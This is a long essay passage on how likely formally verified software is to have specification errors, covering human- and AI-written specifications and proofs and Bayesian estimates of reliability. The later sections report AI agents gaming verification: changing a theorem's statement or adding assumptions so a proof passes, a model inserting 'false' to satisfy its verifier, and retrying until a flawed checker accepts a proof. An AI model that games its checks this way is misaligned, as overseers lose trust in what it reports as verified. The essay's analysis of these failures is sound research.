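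A functional correctness defect is a place where the code departs from its specification, and the proof is supposed to rule those out. Fifteen years without one is good evidence that the proof tools worked, but this count would not include errors in the specification, however much trouble they caused.

The number of specification errors found during the proof work is more informative. Heiser (2009), presenting the finished project, reported that testing had found 16 bugs and verification about 460, of which 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. When a proof fails, someone has to work out whether the error is in the program or the specification. Here about a third of the errors were in early versions of the specification, for a program of no more than about 10,000 lines, though Heiser's slide does not grade them by seriousness.

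seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the proofs' assumptions as the place "where fault can still occur", and at least one of them has failed. Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a cache, which a kernel sometimes has to clear or write back. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, assumed that these operations work correctly and do not affect the behaviour of the C program, but warned that this holds only if the kernel uses them correctly. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 describe a case where the kernel did not. On 32-bit Arm processors, a request to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer mapped could crash the kernel, even in verified configurations. A post on the seL4 mailing list describes a similar halt, in which the kernel allowed a cache operation that the hardware forbids.

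Here, "specification" includes what designers assume about a system's surroundings, so the cache crash was a specification error. The system had a perfect record of functional correctness, and the assumption was public.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a similar record. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and others that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to the MIT notes, all 11 were in unverified parts of the compiler.

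### The wrong constant in libcrux

Cryspen develops libcrux, a library of cryptographic programs, some of which have proofs. In February 2026 its chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". A week earlier, the consultancy Symbolic Software had published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. It replied to Bhargavan on the same day as his post with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes two errors in a specification and one false statement in a proof.

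The specification was for ML-KEM, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers and later decompresses them by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ, and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round this way, one adds half the divisor before dividing and drops the remainder. Half the divisor is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down) and is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4, zero should decompress to zero:

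- correct: (0 × 3,329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 0
- specification: (0 × 3,329 + 1,664) / 16 = 104

In the other specification error, the encryption formula added numbers in one mathematical representation to numbers in another without converting them first. According to Symbolic Software, both errors dated from August 2024, when Bhargavan wrote the first version of the file, and the program itself did both calculations correctly.

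This went unnoticed for 18 months, apparently because the relevant proofs were not being checked. Symbolic Software reports that the build tools were set to accept the proofs in the file linking the program to the specification without checking them, although Cryspen's status document marked that file as fully verified. The README of Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* also listed serialization, the packing of numbers into bytes, among the formally verified parts. The false statement was in the proof for one version of the serialization code, which the build tools also skipped by default.

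Symbolic Software argues that even completed proofs would only have shown that the program matched a wrong definition. This seems wrong, because the program did not match that definition, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and led the developers to the constant. The episode is therefore stronger evidence about proofs that nobody ran than about errors that survive a finished proof. Whether it refutes Bhargavan's sentence depends on whether "the verified code" includes the specification.

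Neither party is neutral. Cryspen was defending its product, while Symbolic Software sells its own services and was angry that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. But anyone can check the arithmetic. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a Symbolic Software paper, raises the total to 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi reports the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though he thinks the two projects manage them differently. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the count at 16, across six projects.

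The best evidence in the episode is probably a less noticed sentence in Bhargavan's post, which says that the developers of HACL* twice in nine years found errors in its high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. HACL* is an older library that Bhargavan helped build. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code, and the C and assembly programs generated from it run in Firefox and Linux. In these cases the code had correctly implemented a mistaken specification. The developers themselves report the errors, so there is no dispute about whether they count, but the right denominator is less clear. The rate is 1 in 1 if HACL* counts as one library, and at most 2 in 7 if each algorithm counts separately, since Bhargavan names seven algorithms and the library has others.

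### Many proofs of one small program

Rushby's probability of imperfection refers to all the programs that comparable engineers might have written for the same problem. For one tiny problem, people really did write them. "Leftpad" adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, so padding "foo" to five places with exclamation marks gives "!!foo". Hillel Wayne, in *Let's Prove Leftpad*, describes how he collected proofs of leftpad programs in as many verification systems as he could. By 2022 he had 22 proofs in 20 systems. His informal specification has three clauses:

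- the output's length is the larger of the target length and the length of the text
- the output begins with padding characters and nothing else
- the output ends with the original text

Luke Plant, in *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad*, ran four of the programs on six short texts, including a musical symbol, an Egyptian hieroglyph, a Hebrew letter with vowel marks, and the word "résumé" typed in two ways. He counted an output as right if it would line up on the screen. The Java program got one of the six right, the Haskell and Lean programs three each, and the Rust program none. He admits that he fed text to the Rust program unfairly, and that with a better method it would have scored the same as the Haskell and Lean programs. An unverified program that ChatGPT wrote in Swift got all six right.

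All the failures come from the phrase "length of the text". A computer may store one visible character as several units, and programming languages count different units. Each proof is valid for the way its own language measures length. Wayne accepted the criticism in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things, and explained that the proofs establish a weaker property than visual alignment. Visual alignment would be hard to prove because the core Unicode standard for text is 1,243 pages long, and it is hard even to state because it may depend on the font. Plant concedes that his own standard fails for emoji, which take up two columns.

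None of the 4 programs is flawed if the problem is to pad text according to the language's own measure of length, but all 4 are flawed if the problem is to line up text on a screen. The rate would be intermediate only if some of the provers had dealt with alignment and others hadn't, and in this small sample none had.

Unlike Knight and Leveson's 27 students, the leftpad provers wrote their own formal specifications. They still shared a mistake, because they all started from the same few words and each language has a ready-made function for measuring length. A rough formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. If flaws in any two of the proofs have a correlation ρ, then n proofs are worth about

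n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the 22 proofs are worth about seven. At 0.5 they are worth about two.

The problem also affects people who build two versions on purpose. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checking each format of solver output with two separately built programs, which turned silent errors into visible disagreements. The paper relies on different proof tools to limit shared errors in the proofs, but concedes that nothing similar limits them in the specifications.

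### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 study on a larger set of deployed systems. Newer systematic work deals mostly with small programs, where errors are easier to count.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for gaps like I1 with a tool that disabled parts of a program at random until an altered version still passed verification. *MutDafny* (2025) turns a similar idea into a general method for programs in the verification language Dafny and tests it on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. If an altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. This is a good way to find behaviour that the program has and the specification omits, but it can't find behaviour missing from both. A tool could expose the gap in IronFleet because the server already removed repeats, but nobody had programmed the missing case on G-VATL, so there was nothing to alter.

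*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of a set of benchmark tasks that test whether AI systems can write verified programs in the language Lean. Each task comes with a reference specification that is supposed to be right. The audit found 80 entries with flawed specifications. In one, an "or" in place of an "and" cancels the requirement that the answer be the longest element. In another, a condition is vacuous when the result is zero, much like Chapar's assertion. The entry numbers go up to at least 160, so if there are no gaps in the numbering, at most about half the entries are flawed. Even a share well below that would be surprising for exercises this small. But no one's safety depended on these specifications, and they had probably received far less attention than those of seL4 or HACL*.

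### What the record leaves out

Seven of these systems have had some outside testing or long-term use: IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, seL4, CompCert, HACL* and libcrux. On a generous count, all but Verdi and CompCert had a specification error, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.67 that the next such system has one. A strict count might include only wrong requirements that passed a completed proof and got into the program. Only HACL* clearly qualifies, which lowers the probability to 0.22.

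A flaw enters the record only if someone finds it, which makes both figures too low. Suppose a fifth of all finished specifications are wrong, and a search exposes half of the wrong ones. The observed rate will be 10%, but a specification in which the search found no flaw still has an 11% chance of being wrong (0.1 out of the remaining 0.9). Nobody knows what fraction a search exposes, and it must vary a great deal. The search for flaws in the 2017 prototypes took more than eight months in total, and seL4's developers run hundreds of tests on every change. Most verified systems probably get much less scrutiny.

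The way cases come to light pushes the figures in the opposite direction. The MIT notes list two more verified systems, Netcore and FSCQ, because something was wrong with their specifications. Netcore's theorem did not cover the packets that the system sends out, and FSCQ's specification of one disk operation did not match what some users expected. An engineer who rereads a specification and finds it sound is unlikely to publish that finding. Symbolic Software went through the libcrux proofs because Bhargavan had said that nobody had found a bug there.

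There is also no clear reason to expect a safety monitor to have the same rate. Three of the seven were research prototypes, with no customer who needed a correct server. HACL* works from published standards that specify exactly what to compute, but the designers of a fuel warning have no such standards. On the other hand, a monitor can be far smaller than any of the seven. Some of these differences would raise the estimate and others would lower it, and nobody has measured any of them, so there is no sound way to adjust 0.67 or 0.22 into a figure for the next system.

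### Thirty thousand clean systems

How many verified systems with sound specifications would an assessor need to see before claiming a probability of 1 in 10,000? For the pump company's four clean systems, the 95% upper bound was the p at which (1 − p)⁴ falls to 0.05. With n clean systems and a small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3 / n

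Statisticians call this the rule of three. Setting p to 1 in 10,000 gives n = 30,000. One wrong specification among them would raise the requirement to about 47,000. Laplace's rule requires only 9,998 clean systems, but it gives an average rather than an upper bound. Even that is more than a thousand times the seven systems on record.

These systems would have to be comparable and independent, and somebody would have to search each one well enough to expose an error. Running one program many times is no substitute. A blogger writing as bshastry ran several ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, against each other about 181 million times without a disagreement, but all those runs concern one standard, and the blogger rightly added that this is not the same as "correct".

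Nobody will ever count 30,000 systems, so a figure like Rushby's has to come from multiplying more modest probabilities. Suppose the first draft of a small monitor's specification has an even chance of containing an error, and four different checks each miss one error in ten. The probability that an error survives is 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 1 in 20,000, which is better than Rushby's. For a system the size of seL4, with 150 initial errors, the checks together would have to miss fewer than one error in a million to match Rushby's figure.

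The multiplication assumes that the checks miss different things. If instead one error in a hundred comes from a misconception that everyone involved shares, so that no check catches it, the probability for the small monitor becomes 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴), or about 1 in 200. Adding a fifth or tenth check barely changes it.

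## Do AI-written specifications and proofs still belong to the old class?

Suppose the pump company has an AI model write the specification and the proof for its next controller. People wrote all 60 verified systems in the assessor's records. The new controller is still a verified monitor, and nobody has statistics on monitors with AI-written specifications. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics would therefore keep the old 4%.

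That is too quick, because the 25 monitors are a sample of what people wrote, and a sample supports predictions only about cases that arise in the same way. A doctor would want a reason before applying a rate from a trial on adults to infants, even though both are patients.

Authorship could matter because people often discover that a specification is wrong while trying to prove something from it. The seL4 team found about 150 specification errors during verification. An engineer who spends months on a proof has many chances to notice that a formula doesn't say what was intended, but proofs now take less of that work. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction a blockchain network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the developers would not be surprised if AI agents, models that carry out long tasks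 by themselves, could now do more than 95% of it. Easier proofs also change which systems people verify, because when a proof took years of expert effort, hardly anyone started one without first thinking hard about the requirements.

Some of the saved effort may go into the specification. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, on a cryptographic protocol, most of the human labour went into definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of work for a library that Windows uses, with people reviewing the formalized standards and main properties and agents writing the proofs. A specification made this way comes from much the same process as the one for HACL*, so the record of human-written specifications still applies fairly well.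 It applies much less well when the model also writes the specification.

### 123 libraries and one machine model

The class of verified software grew suddenly on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

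Libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with small test programs that pass arbitrary bytes to one of the library's functions and watch for a crash. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these existing tests into formal specifications and then wrote the proofs, which the proof checker Rocq checked. So the test writers had already chosen which functions to call and which assertions to include. The proofs cover 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB.

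Claude proved this about compiled machine code, so a model of the machine replaces the compiler in the trusted computing base. The model covers single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. Running the same library on a different kind of processor requires recompiling it, and the proof doesn't cover the recompiled code.

The work exposed real bugs. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would hardly ever try. In another, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Claude repaired bugs and produced new proofs for the repaired programs. RBC-Ukraine also reports that Anthropic cautions that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into each proof.

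The 239 new entries have almost the same specification, "exits normally", which is easy to get right. It doesn't require a decompression library to return the right data, which matters to everyone who uses one. An omission that matters counts as a specification error, so nearly all 239 entries have one, though perhaps none do if we judge them by what the project set out to prove. Neither count helps an assessor much with a pump controller, whose specification has to define when the pump stops.

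People can't settle this question by reading the proofs afterwards. Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles (2026) refers to a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. At that scale, people can review only the statements and the machine model.

### How often models misstate a requirement

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured errors in model-written specifications directly. They used 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 short C programs that people had submitted as solutions, 500 of them correct and 903 wrong. For each program, each of three AI models was given the code and the problem description and asked to write a formal specification, without being told whether the program was correct. A verification tool then tried to prove that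 the program met the specification.

If a program is wrong, a proof against a faithful specification will fail. If the proof succeeds, the specification is either too weak to exclude the mistake or "misled", meaning the model wrote the program's mistake into it. The researchers ran test cases against the specifications to tell faithful ones from those whose proofs failed for some other reason.

The first two columns below are theirs. The last two apply Bayes' rule to their counts, and the final column assumes each model's pass rates would stay the same if only a tenth of the programs were wrong.

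| Model | Wrong programs that got a faithful specification | Valid specifications that let a wrong program pass | Wrong programs among all that passed | The same, if 10% of programs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 33 of 727 | 21% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24% | 69 of 513 | 47% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | 83 of 490 | 53% | 6.5% |

With GPT-5.5, a program that passed had a 21% chance of being wrong in the benchmark and would have a 1.6% chance in the milder population. The model is the same in both cases, but the probability depends heavily on the share of bad programs among those checked, which the researchers set at 64% in the benchmark.

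There are other reasons not to use these as rates for deployed systems. The programs average 33 lines, the models had one attempt, and the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode. Their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement, and it could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. The study may also understate the problem, because the researchers counted a success whenever a correct program passed, without checking the strength of the specification. A specification that accepts every program would therefore count as a success.

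The misled cases are more disturbing, and they make up over half of the wrong programs that passed with each model, including 27 of GPT-5.5's 33. IronFleet's programmers protected against such mistakes by knowing independently what they wanted. A model that copies the specification from the program removes that protection, because it copies the program's mistakes too.

A program is easier to verify against a specification that copies it. In one contest problem, the requirement defines a rhombus of order n step by step, as the previous rhombus plus all the cells that touch its sides, and asks for the number of cells. The program correctly computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it wrote the same formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which is closer to the problem statement,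 and the tool couldn't prove that the program matched it. Across all three models and all 500 correct programs, 23% of the specifications passed when the models saw only the code, and 18% when they also saw the requirement.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran et al., 2026) tested an easier task. Models received 303 C functions with the intended behaviour already stated, in English or in the language of the verifier VeriFast, and had to add the annotations needed for a proof. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the conditions that state what a function requires and guarantees, and changed it in about 8%, even though they had been given it. Nearly all the errors that stopped proofs came from poor knowledge of VeriFast. These errors are harmless to an assessor because the proof visibly fails.

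In one bug-finding test, an AI model was much better at checking requirements than at working them out. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, each of which violates a requirement the program should meet. When the model had to infer the requirement from the code, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When people supplied the requirement, it found 20 and 21 respectively with the same two methods. Even counting the best of three attempts, the model failed to work out the right requirement for about half of the bugs.

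These rates change quickly, so a rate measured on one model soon applies to a model that nobody uses any more. In the harder version of the test, code review by Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed 1 of the 21 bugs, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Part of the gain may be memory, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. Memory doesn't explain all of it, because on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three scores were 0, 1 and 5.

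### lean-zip and the flaw in Lean

Outsiders have attacked one AI-written system the way Fonseca and colleagues attacked human-written ones. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The requirement itself has no size limit, but the theorem covers only data under 1 GiB, as the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026) notes in its summary of a talk about the project.

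*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked a program verified in Lean. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be proved. Sixteen fuzzers executed the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours and exposed no memory error in the proved code.

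They did expose two flaws elsewhere. The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and it used the file size written in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a listed file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The second flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime calculates that it needs 24 + n bytes of memory. It holds this sum as a 64-bit number, which restarts from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program write far more.

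Fonseca and colleagues found this pattern in human-written systems. It is some evidence that machine-written proofs do the same job as human ones, but no evidence about specifications, because a fuzzer that watches for memory errors and crashes doesn't test whether a theorem is the right one to prove. For example, the theorem that decompression undoes compression would, by itself, also hold for a pair of programs that copy the data unchanged.

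Lean has had a worse flaw, in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in summer 2026 a kernel bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd.

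In 2009 Rushby knew of no false theorem that had escaped from a major verification system and done damage, and he put the probability of an unsound tool at 10⁻⁵ or less. The first claim may still be strictly true, since the Collatz disproof passed only briefly and apparently harmed no one, but it is less reassuring than it was. People scrutinized the Collatz result because it was sensational. If the same bug had let through a false proof that a controller always stops its pump, the theorem would have looked like thousands of true ones.

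The way models search for proofs also weakens the old evidence. A person who tries to prove a false statement usually notices that it is false and stops. An agent may keep trying until something passes. If a flawed checker accepts a bad proof attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q at 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 attempts, this probability is 63%. Agents can also do better than chance. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a paper on verifying solver output with two separate checkers, cites a model that learned to satisfy its verifier by inserting the assumption "false", from which anything follows. The paper also reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers.

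Cross-checking is a good remedy for this problem. Programmers have written Lean's kernel separately in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A second kernel can't detect that a theorem is about the wrong thing, so with this precaution Rushby's ranking probably still holds, and the tools remain a smaller worry than the specification.

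### One author in every role

Suppose the pump controller's pipe can withstand an absolute pressure of 7 bar. The sensor measures pressure relative to the surrounding air, so its reading is about 1 bar lower than the absolute pressure. A model that overlooks the difference writes a specification that requires the pump to stop when the sensor reads 7, by which time the pipe is at about 8. If the same model then writes the program, the proof will succeed. If the company asks another copy of the model to review the specification, that copy may well misread "pressure" in the same way.

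Such a reviewer violates the independence assumption behind multiplying the miss rates of several checks, and its review adds almost nothing. People also share misconceptions, as the leftpad proofs showed. But the company's engineer, the pipe's manufacturer and the safety assessor learned about pressure from different sources, while copies of a model all learned from the same ones.

Agents can also make a specification worse while trying to finish a proof. When a proof fails, an agent can repair the program, look for a better proof, or change the statement, which is often easiest. Suppose the requirement is that the pump stops within one second of the pressure passing the limit, and the proof fails because the sensor might stop sending readings. The agent adds an assumption that a reading arrives every tenth of a second, and the proof goes through. The assumption may be sensible, but it may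 also exclude the very failure that causes an accident, and it won't appear in a report that lists the system only as "verified".

Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they gave the models the verifier's feedback and let them revise. The number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose overall from 680 to 799 out of 2,709. But GPT-5.5's total fell from 256 to 251, and the misled and weak specifications did not decline steadily from round to round.

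The obvious defence is to take control of the specification away from the agents. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a person reviews each specification, and the software then rejects any changes to it from the agents that implement it. When the project's own testers attacked these safeguards, they found six gaps in the tools that enforce the process, which the project then fixed. But the paper acknowledges that "a wrong specification can be frozen." The project's two checkers are also not fully separate, because the agents that build the second read the theory behind the first.

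A formal statement is easy to review when it is short. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to about 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem's statement fits on one line, and an automatic comparison confirmed that it matched the version already in Lean's public library. Software rarely allows such a check. Succinct found that a cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of definitions. Anthropic's FlashProve, which produces evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply, consists of a paper, a Lean protocol and a running program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the three agree. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. This seems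 right, though they work for a verification firm and so have an interest in the conclusion.

### Drawing from the imagined population

If the development process is a model with fixed instructions, an assessor can run it a thousand times on the pump requirement and examine the resulting specifications, which would be impossible with a human team. The assessor can then sample the population that Littlewood and Rushby imagined.

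This could work very well for bad formalization. An engineer writes a few hundred requirements with known correct formulas, hides them among real work, and counts how often the model gets them wrong. With enough requirements, the rule of three gives a bound on the error rate. Repeating the count for a new model takes days, whereas the old class had seven systems on record and grew by perhaps one every year or two.

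The method can't detect a requirement that was wrong before the model saw it, such as the 8-bar limit, which would appear in all thousand specifications. It also needs someone who knows the right answers, and those are easiest to know for simple problems.

The samples also share an origin, so they may be correlated. If the correlation is ρ, n cases count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.1, Anthropic's 123 libraries count as about nine independent cases, and 30,000 libraries would count as ten. Supporting a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent clean systems, so the correlation would have to be below about 1 in 30,000. Nobody has measured the correlation for specifications written by one model, and such a low value seems very unlikely when every library also depends on the same machine model.

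Tools other than AI raise the same issue. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses by hand in the first year, each a small program that tells a checker what to check about a function. The work levelled off in late 2025, and then a tool that generates harnesses automatically produced a roughly tenfold increase. The new harnesses are usefully consistent, but a fault in the generator could affect many of them at once.

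One advantage of shared mistakes is that people can search for them together. If somebody discovers that a model confuses two kinds of pressure, every company that used the model can check for that confusion the same week. A class like this would probably go long periods without any flaws being found, and then many members would turn out to be flawed at once. An assessor who looked during one of those periods would estimate far too low a rate.

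### Systems with no past members

A proposal to verify advanced AI itself is the hardest case for any reference class. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable effect.

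The world model is part of the specification, in the sense used for seL4 and the pump, because it consists of assumptions about the system's surroundings. A fuel warning depends on assumptions about sensors and data lines, but a world model for a highly capable AI would have to cover everything its outputs might influence, including people who read them and act on them. The rule of total probability applies as it did to the particle accelerator. If the certified chance of harm is 10⁻⁹ provided the world model is right, almost all of the real probability of harm comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

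The record contains no system of this kind. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half, which is just the rule's starting assumption. The 95% upper bound would be the value of p at which (1 − p)⁰ falls to 0.05, but (1 − p)⁰ is always 1, so every rate up to 100% remains possible.

The approach can start with narrow tasks, for which the assessor has a class of engineering models to draw on. An AI that balances loads on an electricity grid, for example, needs a model of the grid, and engineers have been building and correcting those for decades. Work on code has also started with narrow tasks. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) covers a prototype called PC³, in which a program automatically attaches conditions to every dangerous function call and a language model has to prove them. In the case study this ruled out path traversal, in which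 an attacker uses a crafted file name to get out of the permitted folder. The model only had to cover a file system, and programmers already knew which calls were dangerous. The more general the AI system, the fewer past models resemble the one its proof relies on, and its makers may have only the system's own behaviour to go on.

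## Can a system's own failure-free operation supply the probability?

Once the pump company installs its controller, the plant's operation provides evidence about that controller, so the assessor doesn't have to decide which other systems resemble it. Operation can also expose a hazard that nobody listed. For example, if the thin tube leading to the pressure sensor freezes and the reading sticks at 3 bar, the pump keeps running and the pipe bursts, even if no engineer thought about frost. So each time the controller has to stop the pump and does, the assessor gains some evidence against unconceived hazards as well as known ones.

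To see how much, let p be the probability of perfection that the assessor assigned before installation, and let q be the probability that the controller fails on a demand if it is imperfect. A perfect controller survives n demands for certain. An imperfect one survives them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, provided the demands are independent. The assessor doesn't know q, and so averages (1 − q)ⁿ over the values that q might have. Statisticians write this average as E[(1 − q)ⁿ]. Bayes' rule then gives

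P(perfect | n demands without failure) = p / (p + (1 − p) × E[(1 − q)ⁿ])

With a prior probability of perfection p = 0.9, from the 10% flaw rate for verified software, and n = 1,000 failure-free demands, the result depends on q, the probability that an imperfect controller fails on a given demand. If every q between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, an imperfect controller's average chance of surviving all 1,000 demands is 1/1,001, and the probability of perfection rises to about 0.9999. If q is more like one in a billion, that chance is almost 1, and the probability of perfection stays at about 0.9.

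The table covers the range between these cases. Its first row is the uniform distribution, and each later row concentrates q closer to zero.

| Average failure rate if imperfect | Probability of perfection after 1,000 clean demands | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9999999 |
| about 1 in 1,000 | 0.947 | 0.9999 |
| about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9001 | 0.947 |

Unconceived hazards mostly belong near the bottom of the table. People usually encounter frequent hazards during testing or at another plant, and engineers then write requirements for them. The hazards that remain unconceived tend to need an unusual combination of events, as on G-VATL.

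*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) mentions two exceptions. The guidance system of the European rocket Ariane 5 had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and the Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a timing bug that would appear in more than one start-up in a hundred. A few realistic tests would probably catch flaws like these, so testing is well worth doing. But it removes the large values of q first, and after 1,000 failure-free demands nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the small ones.

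### Haldane's rule

Laplace's rule, applied to demands instead of systems, puts the probability of failure on the next demand at 1/(n + 2) after n demands without a failure. However long the record, the probability that the controller will never fail is zero, because the rule initially spreads probability evenly over failure rates and so puts none on exactly 0. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) trace two centuries of argument about this strange consequence in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*.

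In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a repair. He put half the initial probability on a law having no exceptions at all and spread the other half evenly. For the controller, this is the formula above with p = 1/2 and a uniform q. After n clean demands the probability of perfection is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability that the next demand fails is

1 / (n + 2)²

After 1,000 failure-free demands, Haldane's rule puts the probability of failure on the next demand at about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under Laplace's rule. The controller's chance of handling the next million demands without failure is 99.9% under Haldane's rule and 0.1% under Laplace's.

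The two rules give different answers from the same 1,000 successes because Haldane started with a probability of one half that there are no exceptions, and assumed that any exceptions would probably have appeared early. If an imperfect controller fails about once in a million demands, a starting probability of one half that the controller is perfect is still 0.50 after 1,000 demands without a failure.

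### The least favourable prior

The distribution of q matters a great deal, but few assessors can give one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started a line of work that doesn't require them to. In this approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs and accepts the worst answer that any distribution consistent with them would give.

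Bishop and colleagues applied this approach to the probability of failure, and *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) applied it to the probability of perfection. In that paper, the assessor states a probability p that the system is perfect and a probability x that its failure rate is worse than some value y. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (2016), shows how to find the least favourable distribution.

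A run of successes is least informative when an imperfect system would have been most likely to produce it too, so each portion of the probability goes to the lowest failure rate that the assessor's statements allow. The portion x has to lie above y, so it goes to y itself. The remaining 1 − x − p can lie anywhere between 0 and y, so it goes as close to 0 as possible without reaching it. Systems in that last portion practically never fail. The probability of surviving n demands is then p + (1 − x − p) + x(1 − y)ⁿ, and Bayes' rule gives

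P(perfect | n demands without failure) ≥ p / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

In one of Zhao's examples, the assessor is 90% confident that the system is perfect and gives a 1% probability to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the assessor can claim 90.6% confidence in perfection. No number of further failure-free demands can raise this above 90.9% (0.9/0.99), because a very reliable but imperfect system would produce the same record.

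Zhao calls this disappointing and looks for priors that a reasonable assessor could reject beforehand. The worst-case distribution puts a lump of probability at a single failure rate, which few people would believe, so he tries smooth Beta distributions with a single peak. The table gives his lower limits for p = 0.9. In the first two rows, the assessor gives a 1% probability to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. In the last row, the assessor is sure that any imperfect system fails at least that often.

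| What the assessor believes about an imperfect system | After 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Its failure rate follows a smooth, single-peaked distribution | 0.928 | 0.980 |
| It fails at least once in 1,000 demands | 0.961 | 0.99999 |

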